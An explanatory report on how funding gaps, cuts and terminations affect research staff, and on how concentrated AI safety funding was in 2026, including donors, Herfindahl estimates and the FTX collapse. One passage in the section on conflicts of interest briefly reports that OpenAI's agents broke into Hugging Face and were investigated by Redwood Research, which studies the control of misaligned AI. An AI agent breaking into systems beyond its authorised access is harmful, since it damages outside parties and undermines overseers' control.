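People who left the grant payroll had not necessarily lost their jobs. A university administrator told Tham that graduate students could find a new mentor or teach, but postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate, would have to look for a new job. Universities found it easier to cover essentials such as live animals than salaries. A year after expiry, postgraduate researchers from late single-grant laboratories were still 13 percentage points less likely than their peers to be on any grant's payroll, and graduate students were 6 points less likely.

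*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses tax and census records to trace where people went, which grant records cannot show. It covers about 4,200 staff of 600 single-grant laboratories and 13,500 staff of 1,200 laboratories with several grants. In single-grant laboratories, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the share of staff not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40 percent increase. Among students and postdocs, the share rose by 6.1 points. About half of the people who stopped working in the country appear to have left it permanently. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 percent less than their peers. The gaps had no such effect on staff of laboratories with several grants.

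For every 100 people in single-grant laboratories, a funding gap pushed about three out of American employment, and one or two of those three moved abroad permanently. The loss from any one gap is small, but gaps are common. More than a fifth of the renewals in Tham's sample came late, even though NIH wanted those projects to continue.

The main weakness of both studies is that NIH does not delay grants at random. If it renews its favorite projects first, the staff of laboratories with delayed grants might have had worse prospects anyway. Tham found no sign that these laboratories had been publishing less before the gap. Some of the delay had nothing to do with the quality of the research. In fiscal 1996, when the federal government shut down twice, the National Cancer Institute renewed more than 40 percent of its continuing projects late, while the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious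 Diseases renewed just over 10 percent late.

The gaps had no detectable effect on publications. In a larger sample of about 22,000 renewals, Tham's estimate for single-grant laboratories is close to zero and consistent with a rise or fall of up to roughly 3 percent. Scientists can write up old results while they wait, universities may lend them money, and papers can appear years after the experiments. A funder who looked only at publications would probably conclude that late renewals did no harm.

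### When a whole field loses money

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues cite this decision and measure the effects of cuts of about this size. They identified 61 narrow federal research programs whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had drawn most of their grant money from one of these programs with 16,700 people whose programs never had such a fall.

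Because the money came back, the cuts were more likely to reflect budget politics than a loss of scientific promise. The two groups were also similar in their funding, papers and patents before the cuts.

Although the programs regained their old budgets in less than three years, the researchers' federal funding fell by 28 percent on average and stayed down. Some had needed a new grant in the year of the cut, and by the time money was available again, their students had moved to other projects or they had turned to other sponsors. Researchers who had won an award shortly before the cut were hardly affected.

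| Outcome, per person per year | Average rate | Change after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.30 | 15% fewer |
| Joining a brand-new high-tech company | 23 in 10,000 | 18 in 10,000 fewer |
| Being an inventor on a patent | 23 in 10,000 | 26 in 10,000 more |
| Working at a university | 50% | about 15 points lower |

The lost papers were mostly the more basic and more frequently cited ones, and the additional patents were cited less than usual. Companies replaced part of the missing money, and private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that had any, so total funding fell by only 14 percent. But corporate sponsors usually want rights to the results. Of the patents from this research that private firms owned, over 40 percent belonged to the firm that had paid for the work. A second sponsor can keep a laboratory open but also change what the laboratory works on and who may use the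 results.

The startup result rests on few cases, because very few people in the sample joined a new company in any year. The fall in publications is noisy from year to year, and Babina and colleagues could match people only to a database of biomedical papers. They found no significant effect on wages, whereas Tham and colleagues found a loss of 20 percent. Differences in the people studied may explain this gap, since the 20 percent loss applies only to people in laboratories with no other major NIH grant.

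The two sets of publication results are easier to reconcile, because a laboratory whose renewal is a few months late eventually gets all its money, while the researchers in Babina's study lost over a quarter of their federal funding for years.

### The NIH doubling

A budget can also do damage by growing too fast and then stopping. From 1998 to 2003, Congress raised the NIH budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, according to *Doubling Down*. After inflation, the increase was about 73 percent. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) write in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the doubling's backers in Congress wanted to take ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. The Bush administration finished the doubling in 2003 and then kept the budget roughly flat, before adjusting for inflation.

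A flat budget after rapid growth leaves much less money for new grants, because the agency is still paying for those it awarded during the boom. Suppose an agency has a steady budget of $100 million and awards only five-year grants, paid in equal yearly installments. Each year $20 million goes to new grants and $80 million to old ones. The budget then grows by 14 percent a year for five years, about as fast as NIH's did, and levels off at $193 million. In the last year of growth the agency can put about $44 million into new grants. In the first flat year it has only $34 million for them, 22 percent less. Inflation makes the shortage worse, as does demand from scientists whom universities hired during the boom.

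Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that the surge and slowdown in NIH funding caused substantial adjustment problems in the market for researchers. When NIH made fewer awards, scientists submitted more applications to improve their chances, which overloaded the reviewers. The squeeze hurt young researchers most. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that the doubling of NIH's budget did not appear to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research, and that the harm began as soon as the doubling ended.

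This evidence is weaker than the payroll studies because it comes from a single agency, and nobody can observe what would have happened to NIH under slower growth. It also does not show that the extra money was wasted. NIH had a far larger budget in 2004 than in 1998, and Freeman and Van Reenen objected to the pace of the increase rather than its size. They wanted Congress to pick a target share of national income for research and move toward it smoothly.

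They also argue that a grant trains the researcher as well as paying for results. A younger scientist can use that training for decades, so driving out a 30-year-old prevents more future research than driving out an equally able 60-year-old.

### What it costs to change size quickly

Adjustment costs are what a program loses by changing its size quickly. Suppose two programs each start with 50 experienced researchers and spend $100 million over ten years, and each researcher costs $200,000 a year. One spends a steady $10 million a year, keeps all 50, and gets 500 researcher-years of work.

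The other program spends $14 million in some years and $6 million in others, so its staff varies between 70 and 30 researchers. In the first year, a new researcher does half a year's work and takes up three months of an experienced colleague's time. Researchers who are about to lose their jobs spend three months of their last year looking for new ones and handing over their work.

| Years | Yearly budget | Researchers | Work done per year (researcher-years) |
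|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 million | 70, including 20 newcomers | 55 |
| 2 | $14 million | 70, with 40 about to leave | 60 |
| 3–5 | $6 million | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | $14 million | 70, including 40 newcomers | 40 |
| 7 | $14 million | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | $14 million | 70, with 40 about to leave | 60 |
| 9–10 | $6 million | 30 | 30 |

The uneven program gets 435 researcher-years for the same money, a loss of 13 percent. It gets the least for its money in year 6, when the budget more than doubles but the amount of work rises by only a third, because the 30 people who stayed spend so much of their time teaching the 40 new arrivals. The program also ends the decade with 30 experienced researchers instead of 50.

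Most of the loss comes from training. The loss would be 19 percent if newcomers could do nothing useful in their first year, 4 percent if they needed no training, and 10 percent if half of the people hired in year 6 were former employees who already knew the work. Former employees are harder to rehire if they have moved abroad or to another profession, so the departures that Tham and colleagues found would raise the cost of any later expansion. The example leaves out severance pay and idle equipment, which would add to the loss.

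### The grant terminations of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, NIH internally directed its staff to move resources away from research on diversity, equity and inclusion and other subjects that the new Trump administration opposed. The agency ended grants partway through their terms and canceled meetings of the panels that review applications. Plaintiffs who sued that April counted at least 678 terminated projects worth over $2.4 billion, according to Higher Ed Dive's *What's in NIH's settlement over delayed research funding?*. By the end of the year, nearly 850 terminated grants were at issue in the courts. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* reports thousands of grant cancellations across NIH and the National Science Foundation.

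These totals are hard to settle because the status of individual grants keeps changing. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes how freezes, appeals and reinstatements of NIH fellowships left doctoral students uncertain for months.

Researchers won several of the court cases but did not always get their money. In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, called hundreds of the terminations "void and illegal" and ordered NIH to restore some of the funding (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). In August the Supreme Court paused the restoration of grants worth over $780 million and sent the grantees to a different federal court to claim payment, but it left in place Young's finding that the directives behind the terminations were unlawful.

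On December 29, 2025, NIH settled with 16 states over the delayed applications. It agreed to review them through its usual scientific process and issued 528 decisions the same day. The settlement covered over 5,000 grants but did not cover terminated grants.

Universities won more clearly on overhead costs. NIH had tried to cap its payments for shared costs, such as buildings and administration, at 15 percent of a project's direct costs, when some universities charged more than 60 percent. The cap would have withheld around $4 billion, according to Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants*. Newsmax's *Trump Cannot Slash NIH Research Funding, Court Rules* (2026) reported that in January 2026 an appeals court upheld an order blocking the cap, because appropriation laws had forbidden such limits since 2018.

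The wider dispute was still unresolved in the autumn of 2026. On August 7 an appeals court ruled against a mass freeze of grants by the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies, but said courts could not force the agencies to pay out the grants (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). On September 16 a group of 17 researchers sued NIH in California on behalf of everyone in their position (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Complaint*). They argue that ending grants because of the grants' subject violates the First Amendment (Law360, *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told*).

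A restored grant may still not be renewed. Black Enterprise's *NIH Agrees To Resume Grants Considerations Stalled By Trump Orders* quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, as saying in an interview that the agency could not cut the grants that courts had made it restore, but that "when it comes to renewal, those grants no longer meet NIH priorities." The terminations were interruptions, since NIH selected the grants by subject and its officials did not claim that the experiments had gone badly.

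The administration asked Congress to cut NIH's budget by 40 percent for 2026, but in February 2026 Congress passed a small increase. Congress was therefore not the cause this time, and a scientist could lose an NIH grant even though the agency's budget had grown.

Studies of the effects have so far relied mostly on surveys and early reports. In the survey reported in *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, researchers who train younger scientists said they did not know how they would fund their laboratories, and several had closed theirs or were considering it. Relatively few would choose a scientific career again. Even people who had lost no money reported extreme distress. The survey had no comparison group and probably attracted those with the most to complain about.

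Hiring freezes are firmer evidence that the damage spread beyond the terminated grants. The University of Pennsylvania stopped hiring across its campus on March 10, 2025, and the University of California froze faculty and staff searches throughout its system nine days later, according to *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*. The freezes also closed jobs to young scientists working on subjects the administration had not targeted.

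Nobody has yet published a study of these events that follows people through tax records, which take years to become available. The earlier estimates may be too low for 2025 because a laboratory knows years in advance when its grant expires and can plan for a late renewal, but a termination comes without warning in the middle of the work.

### Losses that recover and losses that last

Most laboratory experiments can resume once the money returns, though restarting takes time. The closest parallel is the closure of laboratories in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic, which a researcher quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* described as "a quick freeze and a slow thaw." Scientists at one large British institute guessed that a six-month delay in their own work would set back major advances for patients by nearly a year and a half, because research groups depend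 on one another's results.

Interruptions do more damage to clinical trials, because patients cannot pause a treatment for six months and then resume it. The disruptions of 2025 affected more than 380 NIH-funded trials, and some may be impossible to salvage even where a court restored the grant. Equipment falls in between. A machine can survive years of storage, but it needs people who know how to run it, and those people never returned to fusion's mothballed mirror machine.

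A team's unwritten knowledge is harder to recover. Its members know which instrument gives false readings and which promising ideas they tried and dropped without publishing. When they leave, a new team with the same budget has to learn this again. The payroll studies do not measure this knowledge, but they show that even a gap of a few months drives away some of the people who have it.

Those studies leave out students who never enter a field, because Tham and Babina could follow only people who had already received money from a grant. The University of Massachusetts admitted fewer doctoral students in 2025 because of the uncertainty, and the applicants it turned away left no payroll record to trace. Some will have gone elsewhere, and a university can admit a larger class later if it still has enough supervisors. But someone who chose another career in 2025 might otherwise have done research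 for 30 or 40 years, so this could be the longest-lasting loss, though it has the least evidence.

### What carries over to theoretical and computational fields

The typical single-grant biomedical laboratory in Tham's sample had four employees and spent $13,900 of its $17,100 a month on staff, against $900 on suppliers. It lost people because it could not pay them, and a theory group of the same size would have the same problem, even though its researchers need only salaries and computers.

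The results on equipment and experiments apply less well to theoretical and computational work. A theorist has no lab animals to maintain and can keep thinking during a funding gap, and a programmer can return to old code. Computing time is also easier to stop and restart than a clinical trial. But a young field with few textbooks may take longer to train newcomers, and training was the largest cost in the worked example.

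Researchers who can program may also find a well-paid job in industry quickly, so a funding gap could harm them less than it harms a biologist but take more of them out of the field. Whether the field loses their work depends on what their new employer has them work on. The increase in patents after federal cuts suggests that a change of sponsor often changes the research. Babina and colleagues' sample included computer science departments, but their publication results cover only biomedical journals, so they don't show what happened to computing papers.

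The most encouraging finding, that a second grant protects a laboratory's staff, requires the most careful interpretation. The laboratories in these studies were at universities, which could offer teaching work or lend money, and a small independent institute may be unable to do either. Their other grants also came from NIH. A second NIH grant helps when the first expires at a bad time, because the two rarely run out together. It protects much less against a decision by NIH itself, and in 2025 a laboratory with three NIH grants on an unwelcome subject could have lost all three.

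## Who pays for AI alignment research in 2026

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna probably fund more than half of the philanthropic work on AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, lists 13 funders and estimates what each gave in 2025 and will give in 2026.

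| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
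| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
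| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors on its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | A starting grant and donations |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

On these figures, funding more than tripled in a year. Manifund's database of AI safety grants, which goes back to 2007, listed a total of $3.5 billion by November 2026. The total expected for 2026 alone is about half that.

Coefficient Giving accounts for almost half of the growth. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Five months earlier, Coefficient had warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. A funder that can change its plans this quickly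 could also cut its giving quickly, although the multiyear grants it has already signed would make the drop more gradual.

### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all funders:

*H* = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + … + *sₙ*²

Dividing 1 by *H* gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. If two funders each pay half, the index is 0.5 and the effective number is 2. If one pays 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the index is 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2.

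In 2025, Coefficient provided 72 percent of the money in Manifund's table. The effective number of funders, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares, was 1.8. Coefficient contributed 0.522 to that sum and all the other funders together contributed 0.019. For 2026, Coefficient's expected share is 54 percent and the effective number is 3.0.

Alignment researchers in 2025 depended on Coefficient about as heavily as AI researchers in the mid-1980s did on DARPA. The other funders would have had to give 26 percent more in 2025 to make up for a 10 percent cut in Coefficient's funding. In 2026, they would have to give 12 percent more to make up for the same percentage cut.

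Other funders would also need people to choose the grants. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have the equivalent of 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people working on this. To reach Manifund's estimate of its giving in 2026, it would have to give away about $83 million for each of them, compared with $13 million per person at Coefficient.

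Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a shortage of staff already holds back money that donors want to give. A commenter replied that part-time evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and that he could name five organizations able to use another $10 million each. Muehlhauser answered that some good organizations were waiting for Coefficient's staff to review them, while others were trying to diversify their funding and found money from other sources scarcer. If he is right, those other funders could not quickly replace Coefficient, however wealthy their donors are.

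### How much the estimates can bear

Coefficient Giving expects its AI funding alone to pass $1 billion, and counts biosecurity separately, at $150 million or more. Muehlhauser also expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics as well as AI, but it warns that its figures are often best guesses.

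The 2025 figure, by contrast, is too broad. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up grants from two of Coefficient's funds, and one of them, which gave $85 million, covers catastrophic risks of every kind. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million may be more accurate, though it may leave out some policy work. Outsiders can check even less of the 2026 figure, because by mid-October Coefficient's public database showed only $287 million in grants from the two funds for that year.

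Several of the other estimates for 2026 are weaker still. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by November 1. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Astralis's $100 million comes from a job advertisement. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, but it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, a pace of about $20 million a year.

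These uncertainties matter for deciding whether the field has become less dependent on one funder.

| Figures used | Coefficient's or Moskovitz's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2025, with Coefficient at $351 million and Astralis at $20 million | 66% | 2.2 |
| 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026, counted by donor | 56% | 2.9 |
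| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation and with Longview still at $60 million | 68% | 2.1 |

The effective number of funders rose by more than half in a year according to Manifund's figures, but it did not rise at all if we use the corrected figures for 2025 and the most cautious ones for 2026. The field certainly has more money than before, but the evidence that it depends less on Coefficient comes mostly from two estimates that nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation and Longview can yet confirm.

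Manifund also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes small grants. If BlueDot grants some of that money to others, it appears in both Coefficient's row and BlueDot's. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's platform. The resulting errors are small because BlueDot and Manifund together account for 1 percent of the 2026 total.

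The table leaves out some large funders too. NVIDIA committed computing time to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years. Adding $50 million a year would raise the effective number for 2026 to 3.2, but a laboratory cannot pay salaries with computing time. The Future of Life Institute gave $7 million in 2025. The US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

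Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund. The institute lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian government's AI safety institute among the fund's backers. Governments therefore fund alignment research, but much less than Coefficient does.

These figures all cover AI safety as a whole, which includes policy, security and training. Coefficient's funding for technical AI safety, the category closest to alignment research, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its annual letter. The other funders do not publish a comparable breakdown, so funding for alignment research alone could be more or less concentrated than the totals in the table.

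### One donor behind several funders

In 2026, Moskovitz pays into Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, so an organization with grants from all three has funding that is less diversified than it appears.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to be a source of money separate from Moskovitz, the field's largest donor. Its 2025 round had a single funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For the main 2026 round, Manifund reports $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's money helped the fund recommend far more than the $14 million to $28 million it had planned, but it also made up 46 percent of the round.

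Lightcone Commons, a platform through which donors share evaluations and split the cost of grants, opened in July 2026. At launch, it said it expected $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round. Tallinn would give his share only if other funders also gave $10 million. The round has since grown to about $45 million, and the platform no longer publishes how much either man is giving.

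Counting these sums as Moskovitz's raises his share of the 2026 total from 54 to 56 percent and lowers the effective number of funders to 2.9. The change is small for the whole field because Coefficient was already so large, but it can matter more to a single grantee. Suppose an organization receives half its income from Coefficient and half from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its grant from the fund is split between the two donors in the same proportion as the whole round. It has two equal funders on paper, but counting by donor, 73 percent of its income comes from Moskovitz and its effective number of funders is 1.65.

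The two ways of counting measure different risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve outside evaluators in 2026, so an organization that a Coefficient grantmaker misjudges can still get some of Moskovitz's money through the fund. But a second set of evaluators doesn't protect organizations if Moskovitz loses much of his fortune or decides to spend it on something else.

Many donors may follow the same adviser. Longview moves most of its money by recommending to wealthy clients which grants they should make. According to Muehlhauser, Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. If one adviser came to doubt a research agenda, several donors could turn against it at once. In that case, the number of donors would understate how concentrated funding decisions are.

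### The $160 million grant to Resolution

When funding is concentrated, a single funder can back a new organization on a large scale. In July 2026, Coefficient announced its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research. That is slightly more than Coefficient gave to all technical AI safety work in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up work on alignment theory and to test the results in small and medium-sized experiments. It wants to pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff.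 Part of the base will go to alignment researchers elsewhere, so some of them will also depend on this grant.

Coefficient confirmed the funding six weeks after the first conversation. A group of smaller funders could hardly have moved as fast. Apart from Coefficient, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give at least $160 million in all of 2026.

Resolution currently has one funder. It hopes to attract others once it has results, and names the OpenAI Foundation and the future wealth of Anthropic's shareholders as possible sources. Part of the grant is conditional on progress, and a lack of progress can be a sound reason to stop paying. But hiring also depends on what AI companies offer the same researchers, so Resolution could miss its target without having done poor research.

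Other organizations have grown quickly on money from Coefficient. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, received a $36 million grant in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. They have also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Many of the large grants of 2026 will therefore come up for renewal in 2028 and 2029. If its budget merely stopped growing by then, Coefficient would have much less left for new projects, as NIH did after its budget doubled.

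### Fortunes tied to AI companies

A field with many donors can still lose most of its funding at once if they all own the same kind of shares. Several of the main donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic named Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (since renamed Macroscopic) among the other investors. It later announced that Tallinn and the Center had also invested in the next round.

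The OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences account for 77 percent of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026. The donors behind all five either own part of a leading AI company or once bought shares in one. The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct link, because it owns a large part of OpenAI.

A research organization can have several funders and still rely on people who invested in the same AI company. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. Moskovitz, Schmidt and Tallinn, who respectively back these three funders, all invested in Anthropic's 2021 round.

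The 77 percent is an upper estimate of the risk, since the announcements do not show how many shares these investors still own or how much of their wealth the shares represent. Moskovitz and Tuna made their fortune from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is now also a large AI developer. Meta's shares could fall along with Anthropic's value, but the company also has a profitable advertising business. If all five funders halved their giving after a fall in AI valuations, the field would lose 39 percent of its expected money. If Coefficient kept its budget and only the other four halved theirs, the loss would be 12 percent, so most of the risk depends on Moskovitz and Tuna's finances.

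Donors can also maintain their giving after their wealth falls. If someone who gives away 3 percent of a fortune each year loses half of it, they can still give the same amount by raising the rate to 6 percent. A foundation that already spends 10 percent a year has less room to do this.

The link to AI companies could soon become much stronger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies went public as planned. If they gave away 10 percent a year, that would be $37 billion. Just 5 percent of that would equal Manifund's total for 2026. If it went to AI safety, the field's funding would double, and at least half of it would depend on the value of two companies.

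This is a modeled estimate that nobody has committed to. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money would reach his organization, because Anthropic's donors were separate individuals. The estimate also depends on share prices. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Ransohoff thought yearly giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

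TNW argues that a fall in AI valuations would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just as the need for checks grew. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall. If investors lost interest because AI had stopped improving, some alignment work would become less urgent. A general stock market fall, caused for example by higher interest rates, would be a clear case of interruption because it would reduce funding without changing the need.

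Donors who own shares in AI companies also have a conflict of interest. When Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its main funder had no documented large stake in the result. Coefficient and Good Ventures have tried to avoid such stakes. When they invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they now donate the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they do not profit from policies they support. This addresses the conflict of interest in new investments, but it does not make their older wealth any safer.

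Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees, and says that no single donor dominates its funds. This makes it the largest funder in Manifund's table that is clearly independent of the AI companies, with 5 percent of the expected total. An outside investor with many AI shares could presumably still donate to it.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the most likely second source of money on Coefficient's scale, but so far it has promised more than it has paid out. In June 2026 it was finalizing over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund estimates $250 million for the year, assuming that more grants will follow. By September the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs and approved over $750 million in grant agreements, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund.

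AI resilience covers biological and cyber threats, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Only model safety is close to alignment research, and the foundation has not said what share of the money will go to it. The foundation also has no application process for AI safety work.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience team. In July 2026 the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program left for the foundation, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November. A new funder can weaken an older one, at least for a while, when both hire from the same small group of grantmakers.

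### What AI companies spend on their own research

AI companies also pay for alignment research by employing researchers. None of this spending appears in Manifund's table, and no reliable total exists, partly because the same researcher may work on safety and on making a product more useful. Pay gives a rough idea of the scale. In its annual letter, Coefficient says that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at large AI companies. At an average cost of $1 million each, a team of 100 would cost $100 million a year, as much as Macroscopic plans to give.

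The companies and the donors also rely on each other for people. Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS reports that over 80 percent of its former students now work in AI safety and security, some of them at the largest AI companies. If donors stopped paying for such programs, the companies would have fewer trained people to hire.

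Suppose five companies each spent $100 million a year on alignment research. Adding that spending to Manifund's figures would lower Coefficient's share to 43 percent and raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 4.7. But the share of money linked to AI companies would rise from 77 to 82 percent. The field would look much less concentrated by the first two measures, but a downturn in the AI industry could threaten a larger share of its funding.

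## How private donors have withdrawn from alignment research

For most of 2022, alignment researchers had a second donor who planned to give on the scale of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. Its staff hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September they had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

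### A donor's bankruptcy

FTX ran out of money in early November 2022. On November 10 the Future Fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees had no notice, and those who had hired staff because they were promised a grant had to find the salaries elsewhere.

The bankruptcy also put at risk money that grantees had already received. Under US law, the estate that collects a bankrupt company's assets to repay creditors can sometimes reclaim payments the company made in the two years before filing. The Future Fund had existed for nine months, so all of its grants fell within that period. Effective Ventures, a charity group that housed several effective altruism organizations, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate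 also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

A demand to repay a bankrupt donor's grant can shorten a grantee's runway as much as losing the next grant. Suppose an organization spends $100,000 a month and has $1.2 million in the bank, half of it from the donor. Having to repay that half would cut the time it has to find new funding from a year to six months.

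Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money. But it also paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it decided how much more selective to be with less money available overall. Jaan Tallinn's giving grew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list $18.1 million for its two rounds in 2022 and $42.3 million for those in 2023. The $24 million increase equals about 15 percent of what the Future Fund had committed, although much of that commitment was for causes other than AI. The announcements do not mention FTX as a reason for the increase.

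FTX's collapse left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. In a forum discussion titled *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz later wrote that the field had seemed to be gaining several large donors when FTX appeared. Another participant thought it had been a mistake to regard two donors as enough. Moskovitz replied that he had seen FTX as "momentum," a sign that more donors would follow, and no longer felt that they would.

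### Good Ventures leaves several areas

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced in 2024 that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas within its existing fields and, by default, would not enter new ones. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of its spending in any one field. ProPublica, which publishes nonprofits' tax returns, lists $377 million in charitable payments by the foundation in one recent fiscal year. At that level of giving, the exits came to less than about $19 million a year across all fields.

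Good Ventures said it had already told the grantees who were immediately affected, but it did not publish a list of the affected areas or say how much notice it gave. Participants in the discussion named wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds. The last concerns whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds, so the decision's effect there was mostly to prevent future funding.

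The foundation said that expanding into so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. It added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

Moskovitz explained more fully in the discussion that each additional area required attention, stress and political influence, which he said were "more finite than capital." He was least willing to accept this for work he was not convinced by. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs, and he preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it. Reputation was one of his concerns, but he considered "PR risk" too narrow a description of them. He also said he felt responsible for all of his grantees, even though he could not know every one.

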